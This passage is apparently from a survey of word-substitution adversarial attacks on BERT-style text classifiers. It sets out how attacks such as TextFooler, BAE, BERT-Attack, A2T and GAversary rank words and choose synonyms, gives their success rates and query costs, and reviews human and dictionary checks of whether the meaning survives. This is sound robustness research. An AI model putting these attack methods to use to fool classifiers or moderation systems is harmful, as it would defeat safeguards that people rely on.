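On reviews, BERT-Attack lowered accuracy only slightly further than TextFooler, but it changed fewer words (4.1% on Yelp, compared with TextFooler's 12.8%) and needed less than half as many queries. TextFooler lowered accuracy more on SNLI hypotheses. Li and colleagues suggest that substitutes proposed from context work less well in very short texts, and an eight-word hypothesis gives BERT little context. A larger victim model gave little protection, with BERT-large's accuracy falling to 12.4% on IMDB and 8.2% on Yelp.

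The published examples vary in how clearly they show a mistake. In one review, "i highly recommend it" became "i inordinately recommend it", and the model's label changed from positive to negative. The new phrase is odd, but few readers would take it for a complaint. In an NLI example, the hypothesis was that all rooms have balconies. When the premise changed from "Some rooms have balconies" to "Many rooms have balconies", the model's label changed from contradiction to neutral. Neither "some" nor "many" strictly rules out "all", so the original label was already open to dispute.

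When BAE could only replace words, it lowered BERT's accuracy less than TextFooler did. BAE reduced accuracy from 95% to 31% on Yelp, from 85% to 46% on IMDB and from 85.3% to 44.1% on MR, while TextFooler reduced it to 27%, 32% and 30.7% in the same experiments. BAE lowered accuracy more than TextFooler, to between 12% and 19% on these datasets, when it could also insert a new word beside each replacement. However, insertion makes it a different kind of attack, because a new word can add an opinion that the writer never expressed.

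BAE's strict similarity threshold is a more likely cause of its weak replacement results than the shared starting weights that Garg and Ramakrishnan propose. They suggest that because the BERT that proposes words and the BERT under attack began with the same weights, the proposals may barely disturb the victim's internal representation of the text. But BERT-Attack's two models also share their starting weights, and it succeeds far more often. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) ran the TextAttack versions of both attacks in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. BERT-Attack required a sentence similarity of only 0.2, while BAE required 0.936. On Yelp reviews of fewer than 80 words, BERT-Attack succeeded on 93.5% of texts and BAE on 31.5%.

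Garg and Ramakrishnan did not test BAE on NLI. Yoo and Qi (2021) later ran it on SNLI in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* and reported a 76.7% success rate against BERT.

### Ranking words and candidates with gradients

Ranking the words of a long review by deletion can take hundreds of queries, but an attacker with the model's weights can rank them all at once. Yoo and Qi do this in A2T, an attack they designed to be cheap enough to run during training. Let L be the model's loss, a number that grows as the model becomes less confident in the correct label, and let eᵢ be the vector of the i-th word. The word's importance is

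I(xᵢ) = ‖∇L with respect to eᵢ‖₁,

which is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. If the tokenizer has split the word, A2T averages the importance of its pieces. The score is high if a small change in the word's vector would change the loss a lot. Unlike a deletion score, it has no sign, so it does not distinguish words that support the correct label from words that count against it.

A2T then tries replacing each word with its neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding space. It checks that the part of speech matches and compares the sentences using a smaller network than TextFooler's. Attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews took A2T 5,988 seconds and TextFooler 17,268 seconds. TextFooler with gradient ranking took 8,760 seconds, so the ranking accounts for most of the time saved.

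Yoo and Qi also built a version, A2T-MLM, that takes its candidates from a masked language model and keeps the same ranking and checks. The table gives success rates against the same fine-tuned BERT models.

| Attack | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T (word vectors) | 42.9% | 20.9% | 25.4% | 53.3% |
| A2T-MLM (masked language model) | 76.6% | 37.7% | 47.1% | 77.9% |
| BAE | 60.5% | 52.6% | 37.8% | 76.7% |
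| TextFooler | 85.0% | 91.6% | 55.9% | 97.5% |
| PWWS | 87.5% | 82.1% | 67.9% | 98.5% |

Changing only the source of candidates raised the success rate by 17 to 34 points. Yoo and Qi suspect that many of the extra successes are false, because a masked language model often proposes words that change the meaning. They noticed that A2T succeeded less often against RoBERTa than against BERT, but A2T-MLM succeeded slightly more often against RoBERTa. If a swap turns a positive review into a negative one, RoBERTa is more likely to label the changed review correctly because it is the more accurate model, and that correct label is scored as a successful attack. Yoo and Qi did not test this explanation, but if it is right, a loose substitution set can make the better classifier look less robust.

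Knowledge of the model's internals can also help to choose between candidates. Meng and Wattenhofer (2020), in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, treat the classifier as an encoder, which turns the text into a vector v, followed by a final part that assigns the label. The decision boundary is the set of vectors at which the label changes. Their attack picks the word whose removal most lowers the correct label's probability and finds the point b on the boundary nearest to v. For each WordNet synonym m of that word, it encodes the altered text as vₘ and calculates

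zₘ = (vₘ − v) · (b − v) / ‖b − v‖.

The score z is how far the synonym moves the text towards the boundary. A synonym that moves the vector a long way can still score low if most of the movement is parallel to the boundary. The attack uses the synonym with the largest z, or keeps the original word if every z is negative, then repeats the calculation for the next word. In one positive review, replacing "great" with "smashing" cut the distance to the boundary from 1.56 to 0.01, and replacing "definitely" with "unquestionably" then moved the text across it.

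The victim models were convolutional and recurrent networks, not BERT. On IMDB, the attack succeeded on 99.1% of reviews against the recurrent network and changed 3.0% of the words, while PWWS succeeded on 84.1% and changed 3.8%. The attack may do better because it chooses each synonym in the text as it stands after the earlier swaps, whereas PWWS chooses all its synonyms in the original text. The geometry may not be the reason, because with two labels and a single final layer, the boundary is flat and the distance to it is proportional to the difference between the two raw scores. The synonym with the largest z is then the one that most lowers the probability of the correct label, and an attacker could find it from confidence scores alone.

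### What a wider search adds

Yoo and colleagues also compared searches that go beyond a single ranked list. A full greedy search tries every permitted swap at every position, keeps the best one, and starts again from the altered text. Beam search does the same but carries forward several texts, for example the best eight. Particle swarm optimisation keeps 60 versions of the text, and each copies swaps from its own best earlier version and from the best version found so far across all 60.

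The results below are for BERT with synonyms from WordNet. The query counts are averages per successful attack.

| Search | Yelp success | Yelp queries | SNLI success | SNLI queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words ranked by deletion | 54.3% | 238 | 46.7% | 30 |
| Words ranked by gradient | 53.7% | 94 | 46.9% | 10 |
| Full greedy search | 63.2% | 1,480 | 49.6% | 19 |
| Beam search, eight texts | 67.3% | 9,674 | 52.6% | 49 |
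| Particle swarm | 74.9% | 28,971 | 51.9% | 975 |

For short hypotheses, the choice of search changed the success rate by only six points. As on Yelp, the source of synonyms mattered far more. Beam search succeeded on 20.1% of SNLI pairs with counter-fitted vectors and on 89.4% with HowNet. For long reviews, a wider search found many more successful combinations but needed far more queries. The number of queries grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text for a ranked list, and to the square of the length for greedy and beam searches.

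The wider searches succeeded with lighter edits. When the attacks used counter-fitted vectors, beam search changed 3.2% of the words in Yelp reviews that every method attacked successfully, while the deletion ranking changed 6.9%.

### Combinations that greedy search misses

A greedy attack never revises a swap, so it can miss a pair of swaps that changes the label only when both are made. Suppose a classifier gives these invented probabilities of "positive" to versions of the phrase "a clever, moving film".

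| | moving | touching | poignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **clever** | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| **smart** | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| **shrewd** | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.41 |

The greedy attack chooses "smart", because 0.80 is the lowest score that one swap can reach. The lowest score it can reach from there is 0.62, with "a smart, touching film", so the attack fails and the text counts as correctly labelled. It never tries "a shrewd, poignant film", which the model labels negative, and every such miss inflates after-attack accuracy. A beam search that kept two texts would also have kept "shrewd" and found the combination.

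*Less is More* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared three attacks on IMDB using the same substitution set. Local search looks for the most damaging change at each step, which takes more queries than following a ranked list, as PWWS and TextFooler do. None of the models had a defence.

| Model | Clean accuracy | PWWS | TextFooler | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 94.1% | 34.7% | 36.2% | 3.5% |
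| Convolutional network | 88.7% | 2.3% | 5.8% | 2.0% |
| Recurrent network | 87.4% | 2.4% | 8.2% | 0.9% |

Under PWWS, BERT correctly labels about a third of the reviews and seems far more robust than the older networks. For most of those reviews, local search finds a permitted combination of synonyms that changes the label, which shrinks BERT's lead over the convolutional network from 32 points to 1.5. On AG News, BERT leads by 71.8% to 57.2% under PWWS but trails by 50.2% to 52.1% under local search.

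These figures weaken the earlier evidence that pre-training protects a classifier, because that evidence came from TextFooler's greedy search. BERT may mainly be harder to attack with few queries. That still helps against an attacker who has to pay for each query, but it is weaker protection than if no substitution could succeed.

### An evolutionary attack from June 2026

GAversary, the attack by Singh and colleagues, again uses a genetic algorithm. It stores each candidate as a list of positions and replacement words, starting with up to five swaps in each. It can replace any word except a function word, and it uses up to four words on either side to judge which replacements fit. The paper's description gives 60 candidates and 20 rounds, but its table of settings lists 20 candidates and 30 rounds, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to check the code.

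Its best result, the fall to 5.8%, was against a convolutional network on MR. BERT held up better.

| BERT under attack | BAE | A2T | GAversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR, from 84.2% | 36.5% | 59.8% | 19.5% |
| Words changed, MR | 13.7% | 12.0% | 20.7% |
| Queries, MR | 63 | 18 | 133 |
| AG News, from 95.1% | 81.6% | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Words changed, AG News | 7.3% | 7.7% | 12.3% |

GAversary has no part-of-speech check and no minimum similarity, while BAE and A2T have both, so the comparison cannot show that evolutionary search itself is better. Singh and colleagues did not include TextFooler, which had already lowered a different copy of BERT to 11.5% accuracy on MR in 2019 while changing fewer words.

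In one published example, an attack without these checks turned "a powerful, naturally dramatic piece" of film-making into "a emphatic, naturally whopping piece". The stricter attacks also made bad swaps. BAE replaced "powerful" with "short" in the same sentence, and A2T changed "Wednesday" to "Thursday" in a news item.

### Comparing success rates across papers

The same attack on the same kind of model can produce very different figures, as the table shows for BAE against fine-tuned BERT. The rates for Garg and Ramakrishnan and for Singh and colleagues are calculated from the accuracies they reported.

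| Study | Yelp texts | Success on Yelp | Success on MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and Ramakrishnan | single sentences, 12 words on average | 67% | 48% |
| Yoo and Qi | customer reviews | 38% | 53% |
| Hauser and colleagues | reviews under 80 words | 32% | not tested |
| Singh and colleagues | not tested | not tested | 57% |

On MR, where everyone attacked single sentences, the figures are within ten points of each other, but on Yelp the highest is more than twice the lowest. Garg and Ramakrishnan's Yelp and IMDB test sets each had 100 short sentences, although the names usually refer to collections of full reviews. A single sentence may contain only one word of opinion, while a long review can express the same opinion several times. With only 95 attempted texts, a success rate of 67% also has a margin of error of about nine points either way, compared with about three for 1,000 texts. The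 similarity threshold was 0.8 in the original paper but 0.936 in the version that Hauser and colleagues ran.

The number of queries allowed can change which attack looks strongest. Yoo and colleagues found that ranked word lists did best on Yelp when the attacker had few queries, and that greedy and beam searches overtook them as the limit rose. On SNLI, ranking a handful of words did not help enough to justify the queries it used.

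Hauser and colleagues measured the effect of a word-similarity threshold while keeping BERT and the test texts the same. They required every replacement to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original word, using the counter-fitted vectors, a rule TextFooler already followed.

| Attack | Yelp, original rules | Yelp, shared rule | AG News, original rules | AG News, shared rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
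| TextFooler | 90.5% | 90.5% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| PWWS | 92.2% | 33.3% | 65.0% | 16.4% |
| BERT-Attack | 93.5% | 49.5% | 79.4% | 20.7% |
| BAE | 31.5% | 0.4% | 14.3% | 0.3% |

BERT-Attack was the most successful attack on Yelp under its own rules but fell far behind TextFooler under the shared rule. BAE had the strictest sentence check of the four, but it almost stopped working under the shared rule because nearly all its successes had depended on words that the vectors place far from the original. The shared rule favours TextFooler, which draws its candidates from those same vectors. Its cut-off of 0.5 is also arbitrary, and choosing a better cut-off requires knowing which swaps readers think keep the meaning.

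## Studies that ask people whether the meaning survived

How people understand the altered text determines whether a successful attack exposes a mistake by the classifier. Between 2019 and 2023, several research groups asked human raters about this. Their results range from strong approval of TextFooler's examples to an estimate that about 96% of its successful attacks are invalid. The groups asked different questions, which probably explains much of the gap.

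### The ratings published with TextFooler

Jin and colleagues collected ratings of 100 altered sentences from MR and 100 altered pairs from SNLI. Two native English speakers with a university-level education completed each of three tasks:

- They labelled a shuffled mix of original and altered texts. The labels for the two versions agreed on 92% of the MR sentences and 85% of the SNLI pairs.
- They judged whether each altered text was similar to its original (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). The average was 0.91 on MR and 0.86 on SNLI.
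- They scored the grammar from 1 to 5. The average fell only from 4.22 to 4.01 on MR and from 4.50 to 4.27 on SNLI.

The SNLI examples came from attacks on BERT, but the MR examples came from attacks on a recurrent network. TextFooler changed 16.7% of the words in MR sentences when it attacked BERT, compared with 14.9% when it attacked the recurrent network, so the MR sentences that fooled BERT may have kept slightly less of their meaning. With 100 texts, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way for the 92% figure and seven for the 85% figure.

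Even at face value, the SNLI result makes the attack look less effective. If the swaps changed the correct label in 15% of the successful attacks, and those attacks are not counted as successes, BERT's after-attack accuracy would be about 17%, which is still very low but about four times the published 4.0%.

Attack papers at the time normally used small panels of human raters. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports two raters for TextFooler, three each for BAE and BERT-Attack, six for PWWS and 20 for the genetic attack.

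### Asking directly about meaning

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, objected to asking whether two texts are "similar", because people tend to say yes if the texts share most of their words, even when the meanings differ. They instead showed raters the two versions side by side with the differences highlighted, and asked them how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Ten crowdworkers rated each example.

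TextFooler's successful attacks on BERT scored 3.28 on average, which is close to "not sure". The genetic attack's examples, which came from attacks on a recurrent network, scored 2.70. The raters also disagreed, and on average only about five of the ten chose the most common answer for a given example.

A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Some are errors that people rarely make, such as "a" or "an" before a plural ("a grates, lanky flick"), which the checker found 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the altered versions. Raters who saw single MR sentences and guessed whether a computer had altered them were right 69.2% of the time; random guessing would give 50%.

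Morris and colleagues also printed ten randomly chosen attempts on MR, which vary a lot in quality. In one, TextFooler changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", and BERT's prediction changed from negative to positive with 99.8% confidence. The swap removes the criticism, so the new label is at least defensible. In another, replacing "a passable date film" with "a presentable date film" caused the same change in prediction. The opinion barely changed, so the model does seem to be at fault.

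### Raising the limits until raters agree

Morris and colleagues then looked for similarity limits at which raters would, on average, agree that the meaning survived. They first asked people about pairs of words and chose a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 between word vectors. Using that limit, they generated examples at five levels of sentence similarity and had people rate 100 from each. The average rating reached "agree" at a sentence similarity of 0.98. They built both limits and a grammar checker into a version of TextFooler called TFAdjusted. TFAdjusted uses a different sentence encoder from the original, so their sentence similarity thresholds are not directly comparable.

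The table gives the success rates against BERT and the average ratings of meaning.

| Dataset | TextFooler's success | TFAdjusted's success | TextFooler's rating | TFAdjusted's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated | not rated |
| MultiNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated | not rated |

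The attack's success rate fell by at least 71 percentage points on every dataset, mostly because of the limit on word similarity. With only that limit removed, the rate rose back to 74.6% on Yelp and 69.8% on SNLI. With only the limit on sentence similarity removed, the rates were 22.9% and 31.2%. Removing only the grammar checker made little difference.

A better search probably would not have recovered much of the loss, at least for short texts. Under the TFAdjusted limits, a genetic algorithm succeeded on 12.0% of MR sentences, compared with 10.6% for TextFooler's greedy search, and needed about 4,400 queries instead of 27.

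The remaining 5% to 15% is a rough count of valid attacks. As Hauser and colleagues pointed out, a limit based on the average rating lets through some swaps that change the meaning and blocks some valid ones. But some of the remaining successes are hard to dispute. In a review that began "Skip the film", changing "film" to "films" changed BERT's label.

### Judging one swap at a time

Hauser and colleagues asked workers about single word swaps, arguing that workers who compare two long texts will not bother with the details. For each of four attacks on BERT, they collected 100 swaps to show as bare word pairs and another 100 to show in an 11-word window with the changed word highlighted. Ten workers rated each bare pair, and five rated each swap in context. The ratings ran from 1 ("strongly disagree" that the meaning is preserved) to 7 ("strongly agree"), with 5 meaning "somewhat agree".

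| Attack | Average, words alone | Average, in context | Above 5, words alone | Above 5, in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 22% | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 21% | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 4% | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 0% | 3% |

The workers at least somewhat accepted fewer than a quarter of the swaps, even for TextFooler. The scores for PWWS fell sharply once workers could see the context. PWWS pools the synonyms for all of a word's meanings, so a pair can look reasonable on its own but be wrong in the sentence. The two attacks that use a masked language model scored lowest, because a word can fit the context and still mean something different from the original.

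In a trial run by Hauser and colleagues, many crowdworkers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning of a sentence. The researchers then added a warning with that example to the instructions for the word pairs, along with test questions with obvious answers. The warning was necessary, but it may also have made the workers stricter about borderline cases.

### From single swaps to whole attacks

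Most successful attacks change several words, so the share of good swaps is not the share of good attacks. Hauser and colleagues call an attack valid only if every swap in it is valid. Let p be the probability that a single swap passes, and qᵢ the share of successful attacks that change exactly i words. If the swaps in a text pass or fail independently, the share of valid attacks is

q₁p + q₂p² + q₃p³ + …

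For TextFooler, p = 0.24, so an attack with one swap is valid 24% of the time, one with two swaps 5.8%, one with three swaps about 1.4% (0.24³), and one with five swaps less than 0.1%. The overall share of valid attacks therefore depends mostly on how many need only one or two swaps. When Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler on their training texts, attacks with one or two swaps made up 26% of the successes on Yelp and 11% on AG News.

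Using the number of words the attacks actually swapped, they estimated that about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks were valid, along with a slightly smaller share of PWWS's, less than 2% of BERT-Attack's and about 1% of BAE's.

The independence assumption could make these estimates too low. Some texts contain more words with good synonyms than others, so good swaps may cluster in certain texts. Suppose p is 0.48 in half of the texts and zero in the other half. The average is still 0.24, but 5.5% of three-swap attacks would be valid, four times the estimate under independence. Even if every text had either all good swaps or all bad ones, only 24% of attacks would be valid, regardless of how many words they swapped.

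Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that the swaps are not independent but think their estimate is generous. They expect readers to be less forgiving of a text with several changes, even if each change is acceptable on its own. They also note that most of the attacks choose the final swap to keep the sentence similar, so the earlier swaps tend to be worse than average. The second reason applies only to texts with at least two swaps. If an attack changes only one word, that swap is the final one and should pass more than 24% of the time. Since attacks with one swap contribute so much to the total, the estimate could be too high or too low.

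The requirement that every swap be valid matters more than the independence assumption. Suppose an attack on a restaurant review replaces "awful" with "dreadful" and "Tuesday" with "Thursday". The second swap changes a fact, so the attack counts as invalid, but the review is still a complaint, and a classifier that now labels it positive is wrong. The estimate of 96% to 99% therefore doesn't measure how often BERT's new label was correct.

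### Tighter limits on TextFooler

Hauser and colleagues applied a minimum word similarity of 0.5 to all four attacks, which sharply cut the success of PWWS and BERT-Attack. Even so, the limit is mild, because every TextFooler swap already meets it and workers accepted only about a quarter of those swaps.

TextFooler's sentence check compares each new version only with the previous one, so a series of small changes can take the text far from the original. Hauser and colleagues changed the check to compare every version with the original, then raised the limits in steps.

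| Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | Success on AG News | Success on Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 7.5% | 11.1% |

The limits in the second row gave success rates of 85.0% and 90.5% with the original way of comparing sentences. Most of the fall on AG News therefore came from correcting the comparison rather than tightening the limits. The last row is close to the TFAdjusted results, although the two groups used different limits, encoders and copies of BERT.

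People were more likely to accept a swap when either similarity score was high, so the similarity limits remove bad swaps more often than good ones. But the limits are imperfect substitutes for human judgement, so the rates in the table include some invalid attacks.

### Same meaning or same label

Dyrmishi and colleagues put both questions to a much larger group of 378 participants. They attacked DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, with nine methods on IMDB, MR and Yelp, using texts of up to 50 words. Participants first labelled original and altered texts as positive or negative, seeing only one version of each. They then compared other altered texts with their originals and rated whether the meaning was preserved, choosing no (1), somehow (2), almost (3) or yes (4).

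| Attack | People gave the original label | Meaning preserved, 1 to 4 | People suspected a computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original texts) | 88.8% | – | 21.4% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 | 61.5% |
| Genetic attack, faster version | 84.2% | 2.67 | 46.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.07 | 63.9% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 | 50.6% |

These figures largely reconcile the earlier studies. People labelled TextFooler's examples almost as accurately as the originals, which supports Jin and colleagues' finding of high label agreement. Yet they rated the meaning about halfway between "somehow" and "almost" preserved, which fits the doubts raised in the later studies. A clumsy swap can change what a sentence means while still leaving the writer's opinion easy to recognise.

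BAE's result is much worse. People gave its texts the original label 55.4% of the time, which is barely above chance with two labels, so many of its "successes" are texts whose sentiment had changed or become unclear. The sample gave equal weight to light and heavy alterations, up to 40% of the words, so the texts may not be typical of each attack's output. However, Dyrmishi and colleagues found no relation between the share of changed words and how often people gave the original label.

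The wording of the question seems to affect people's ratings a great deal. The next table shows the meaning ratings for TextFooler on a common scale from 0 to 1.

| Study | What raters judged | Average | On a 0–1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, MR | whether two sentences were similar | 0.91 of 1 | 0.91 |
| Morris and colleagues | whether the highlighted changes preserved the meaning | 3.28 on 1–5 | 0.57 |
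| Dyrmishi and colleagues | whether the altered text preserved the meaning | 2.47 on 1–4 | 0.49 |
| Hauser and colleagues | whether one highlighted swap preserved the meaning | 3.47 on 1–7 | 0.41 |

The conversion is rough, because "ambiguous" on one scale may not mean the same as "not sure" on another. The studies also used different raters, datasets and victim models, and none of them varied only the wording of the question. Still, the one high score came from the only study that asked about similarity, and the lowest came from the study that isolated a single swap.

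Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, treat keeping the label and staying similar to the original as separate requirements. Changing "good" to "tolerable" leaves a sentence looking much the same but may reverse its sentiment. They think human judges should decide whether the original label still applies, because an automatic measure cannot.

For sentiment analysis, the right test of whether the classifier made a mistake is the label, and most of TextFooler's successes pass it. Discarding the 14% of examples that people labelled differently raises BERT's after-attack accuracy on MR only from 11.5% to about 22%. This estimate is rough because the 14% comes from DistilBERT and three datasets combined, and because people would have disagreed with some of the labels on the original texts too. Even so, it suggests far less robustness than the TFAdjusted results do. The stricter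 test of whether the meaning survived matters for the claim that ordinary synonyms fool the model, and for attackers who need their message to reach readers intact.

In NLI, the two questions are harder to separate because the label depends on exactly what the hypothesis claims. A rater might reasonably call two hypotheses similar if they differ only by a swap of "kid" for "girl", even though that swap can change the correct label. The best test is to show new raters the premise with the altered hypothesis and ask them for a label. Of the studies described here, only the one by Jin and colleagues did this, with two raters and 100 SNLI pairs. Morris and colleagues ran TFAdjusted on both NLI datasets but collected no human ratings there. There is therefore much less evidence that attacks keep the correct label in NLI than in sentiment classification.

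### When people choose the words

Programs struggle to find valid attacks, so people might do better. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues asked 43 crowdworkers to fool a RoBERTa classifier with 93.8% clean accuracy on IMDB reviews. The workers could only replace single words and were told to preserve meaning and grammar. The screen coloured each word by its importance and showed how every attempt changed the model's confidence. After some practice tasks, each worker made at least 15 attempts on each of four reviews.

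The workers fooled the model on 48.8% of 170 reviews when told to preserve meaning and grammar. In an earlier practice task without that instruction, their success rate was 86%. Language-processing researchers succeeded less than 48.8% of the time in a separate trial.

A new group of people then rated the sentiment and naturalness of the results, with three or four ratings per text on average. For comparison, Mozes and colleagues ran four attack programs on the same reviews. The table's last two columns cover only the successful examples that kept their sentiment.

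| Who chose the words | Success rate | Successes that kept the sentiment | Fall in naturalness, 5-point scale | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 0.50 | 11 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 0.67 | 515 |
| Genetic attack | 38.2% | 86% | −0.16 | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 0.20 | 293 |
| Particle swarm | 100% | 82% | 0.17 | 140,956 |

People preserved the sentiment less often than any of the programs did, even though they understood the reviews and were told to preserve the meaning. A likely reason is that they had far fewer attempts. A program can try hundreds of dull combinations until one fools the model, while a person with 15 or 20 attempts will be tempted to weaken the words that carry the opinion. Multiplying the first two columns suggests that people found a sentiment-preserving attack for about 28% of the reviews, compared with about 92% for TextFooler.

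All of these shares are probably too high, because Mozes and colleagues left out 80 texts whose average sentiment rating was exactly neutral. An attack that turns a clear opinion into a neutral one has not preserved the original sentiment.

The human examples were not significantly more or less natural than the successful examples from any program, although there were so few human examples that the comparison could have missed a modest difference. They contained fewer new grammatical errors than the examples from most programs. According to the grammar checker, 35% of the human examples had more errors than the original text, compared with 57% of TextFooler's and 92% of BAE's.

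One review shows that a text can keep its label after a very bad swap. The reviewer called a film one of the "dullest" they had ever seen, and TextFooler changed the word to "neatest", which switched RoBERTa's prediction to positive. The raters still gave the review the lowest possible sentiment score, 1.0, presumably because the rest of it left no doubt about the reviewer's opinion. They gave it 4.0 for naturalness. The attack is clearly invalid by the standard of Hauser and colleagues, but it did expose a mistake by RoBERTa, which apparently gave one word too much weight in a review that people found entirely negative.

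### Ratings from 2025 and 2026

More recent work shows that an attack can score high on automatic measures and still get very poor human ratings. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that combines beam search with words from a masked language model and can also delete words. The attack succeeded on at least 97% of texts in most tests. Raters in a 2024 competition judged that only 7% of a sample of its examples preserved the meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense.

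The sample came from a fact-checking dataset, and 96% of it was attacks on an adversarially trained RoBERTa model. An automatic measure had given the attacks on that model and dataset an average similarity of 0.84 out of 1. Fazla and colleagues suspect that the language model caused most of the changes in meaning, since it sometimes proposed antonyms, and that the deletions caused much of the nonsense. Their score was the lowest in that round of the competition. Fact-checking may also be a hard test, because changing one name or number can turn a claim into a different one.

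Some studies still use small panels. *Q-FAKER* (2025) describes an attack that works without querying its target and generates its examples with a language model instead of swapping single words. Four people judged the label, meaning and naturalness of the results, and the paper reports that the method preserves meaning well. The researchers also had ChatGPT evaluate the texts, citing concerns about the reliability of human raters.

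Singh and colleagues themselves discuss the quality of sample substitutions from the evolutionary attack of June 2026. They describe replacing "Congress" with "Senate" in a news item as subtle. The swap leaves the story's topic unchanged, so a classifier that changes its label has probably made a mistake. But the Senate is only one chamber of Congress, so a rater asked whether the meaning survived could fairly answer no.

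## Checks of the substitutes against a dictionary

People's ratings of meaning depend heavily on how researchers word the question, whereas a dictionary provides the same test for every attack. A substitute passes if the dictionary lists it as a synonym for the original word's meaning in that sentence. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) applied this test to tens of thousands of swaps and found that most failed. They also found serious gaps in each of the automatic checks that attacks use to remove bad substitutes.

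### Word senses and WordNet

Most common words have several meanings, or senses, and two words are rarely synonyms in all of them. WordNet therefore lists synonyms by sense. Each synonym set contains the words that share one meaning, so a word with five senses belongs to five sets. For example, one set contains "good", "right" and "ripe" in the sense of "most suitable for a purpose". "The time is ripe" means much the same as "the time is right", but "ripe" can't replace "good" in "a good film".

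Chiang and Lee use the review "I highly recommend it" as an example. Here "recommend" means to express a good opinion of something, and the only other word in WordNet's set for that sense is "commend". "Recommend" can also mean to push for something, and its synonyms in that sense are "urge" and "advocate". "I highly commend it" keeps the reviewer's meaning, while "I highly urge it" does not. PWWS pools the synonyms for every sense, so it treats all three words as candidates.

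### The audit of PWWS

Chiang and Lee examined 4,140 successful PWWS attacks on a BERT classifier fine-tuned on AG News. The attacks replaced 26,600 words in total. For each replacement, a program used the sentence to choose the most likely WordNet sense of the original word, and Chiang and Lee then checked which synonym set the substitute came from.

Only 20.2% of the substitutes were synonyms of the original word in the sense used in the text, and 75.4% were synonyms of it in another sense. About 3.8% were other forms of the original word, such as "recommendation" for "recommend". On average, an altered text had about five substitutes from the wrong sense and only one or two from the right one. In one news item, a company that "wins grant to study peptides" became one that "profits yield to bailiwick peptides". WordNet lists "bailiwick" as a synonym of "study", but only in the sense of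 a field of knowledge.

The program that chose the senses makes mistakes, and WordNet's distinctions are so fine that people also disagree about which sense applies. These errors probably make the sense-matched share too low, because a good synonym counts only if the program picked the right sense from several. But even if the true share were twice as high, most of the swaps would still fail the check.

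In their appendix, Chiang and Lee give a slightly different breakdown for the same PWWS swaps, along with figures for three other attacks on BERT classifiers for AG News.

| Attack | Swaps | Sense-matched synonym | Synonym of another sense | Another form of the word | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 26,600 | 16.2% | 73.2% | 3.9% | 6.7% |
| TextFooler | 49,510 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 5.0% | 90.9% |
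| BAE | 2,380 | 0.9% | 1.6% | 7.7% | 89.7% |
| TFAdjusted | 1,227 | 4.3% | 9.6% | 43.2% | 42.9% |

PWWS takes its substitutes from WordNet, so the 6.7% in its last column probably reflects sorting errors. For TextFooler and BAE, about nine in ten substitutes are not WordNet synonyms of the original word in any of its senses. Eight of the BAE substitutes in the last column are antonyms.

### What the candidate lists contain

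An attack can only choose from its candidate substitutes, so Chiang and Lee also examined the candidate lists. For each word that TextFooler replaced in AG News, they collected 30 candidates from each of three sources. The table shows the average number of candidates of each type.

| Source of 30 candidates | Sense-matched synonyms | Synonyms of another sense | Antonyms | Other forms of the word | None of these |
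|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, original word masked | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, original word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

The counter-fitted vectors produced one sense-matched synonym for every four or five words, and BERT with a masked word produced one for every 12 or 13. Leaving the word visible helps a little, but it also doubles the number of other forms of the same word. (Chiang and Lee attribute masking to BERT-Attack and the visible word to BAE, which is the reverse of how the two attacks work, but this does not affect the counts.)

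Part of the shortfall is unavoidable when an attack uses a fixed number of candidates, because some words have few synonyms. WordNet lists only one sense-matched synonym for "recommend" in the film review, so a list of 30 candidates would have to include 29 weaker ones. Chiang and Lee note that shorter lists might contain fewer bad words but often lower the attack's success rate.

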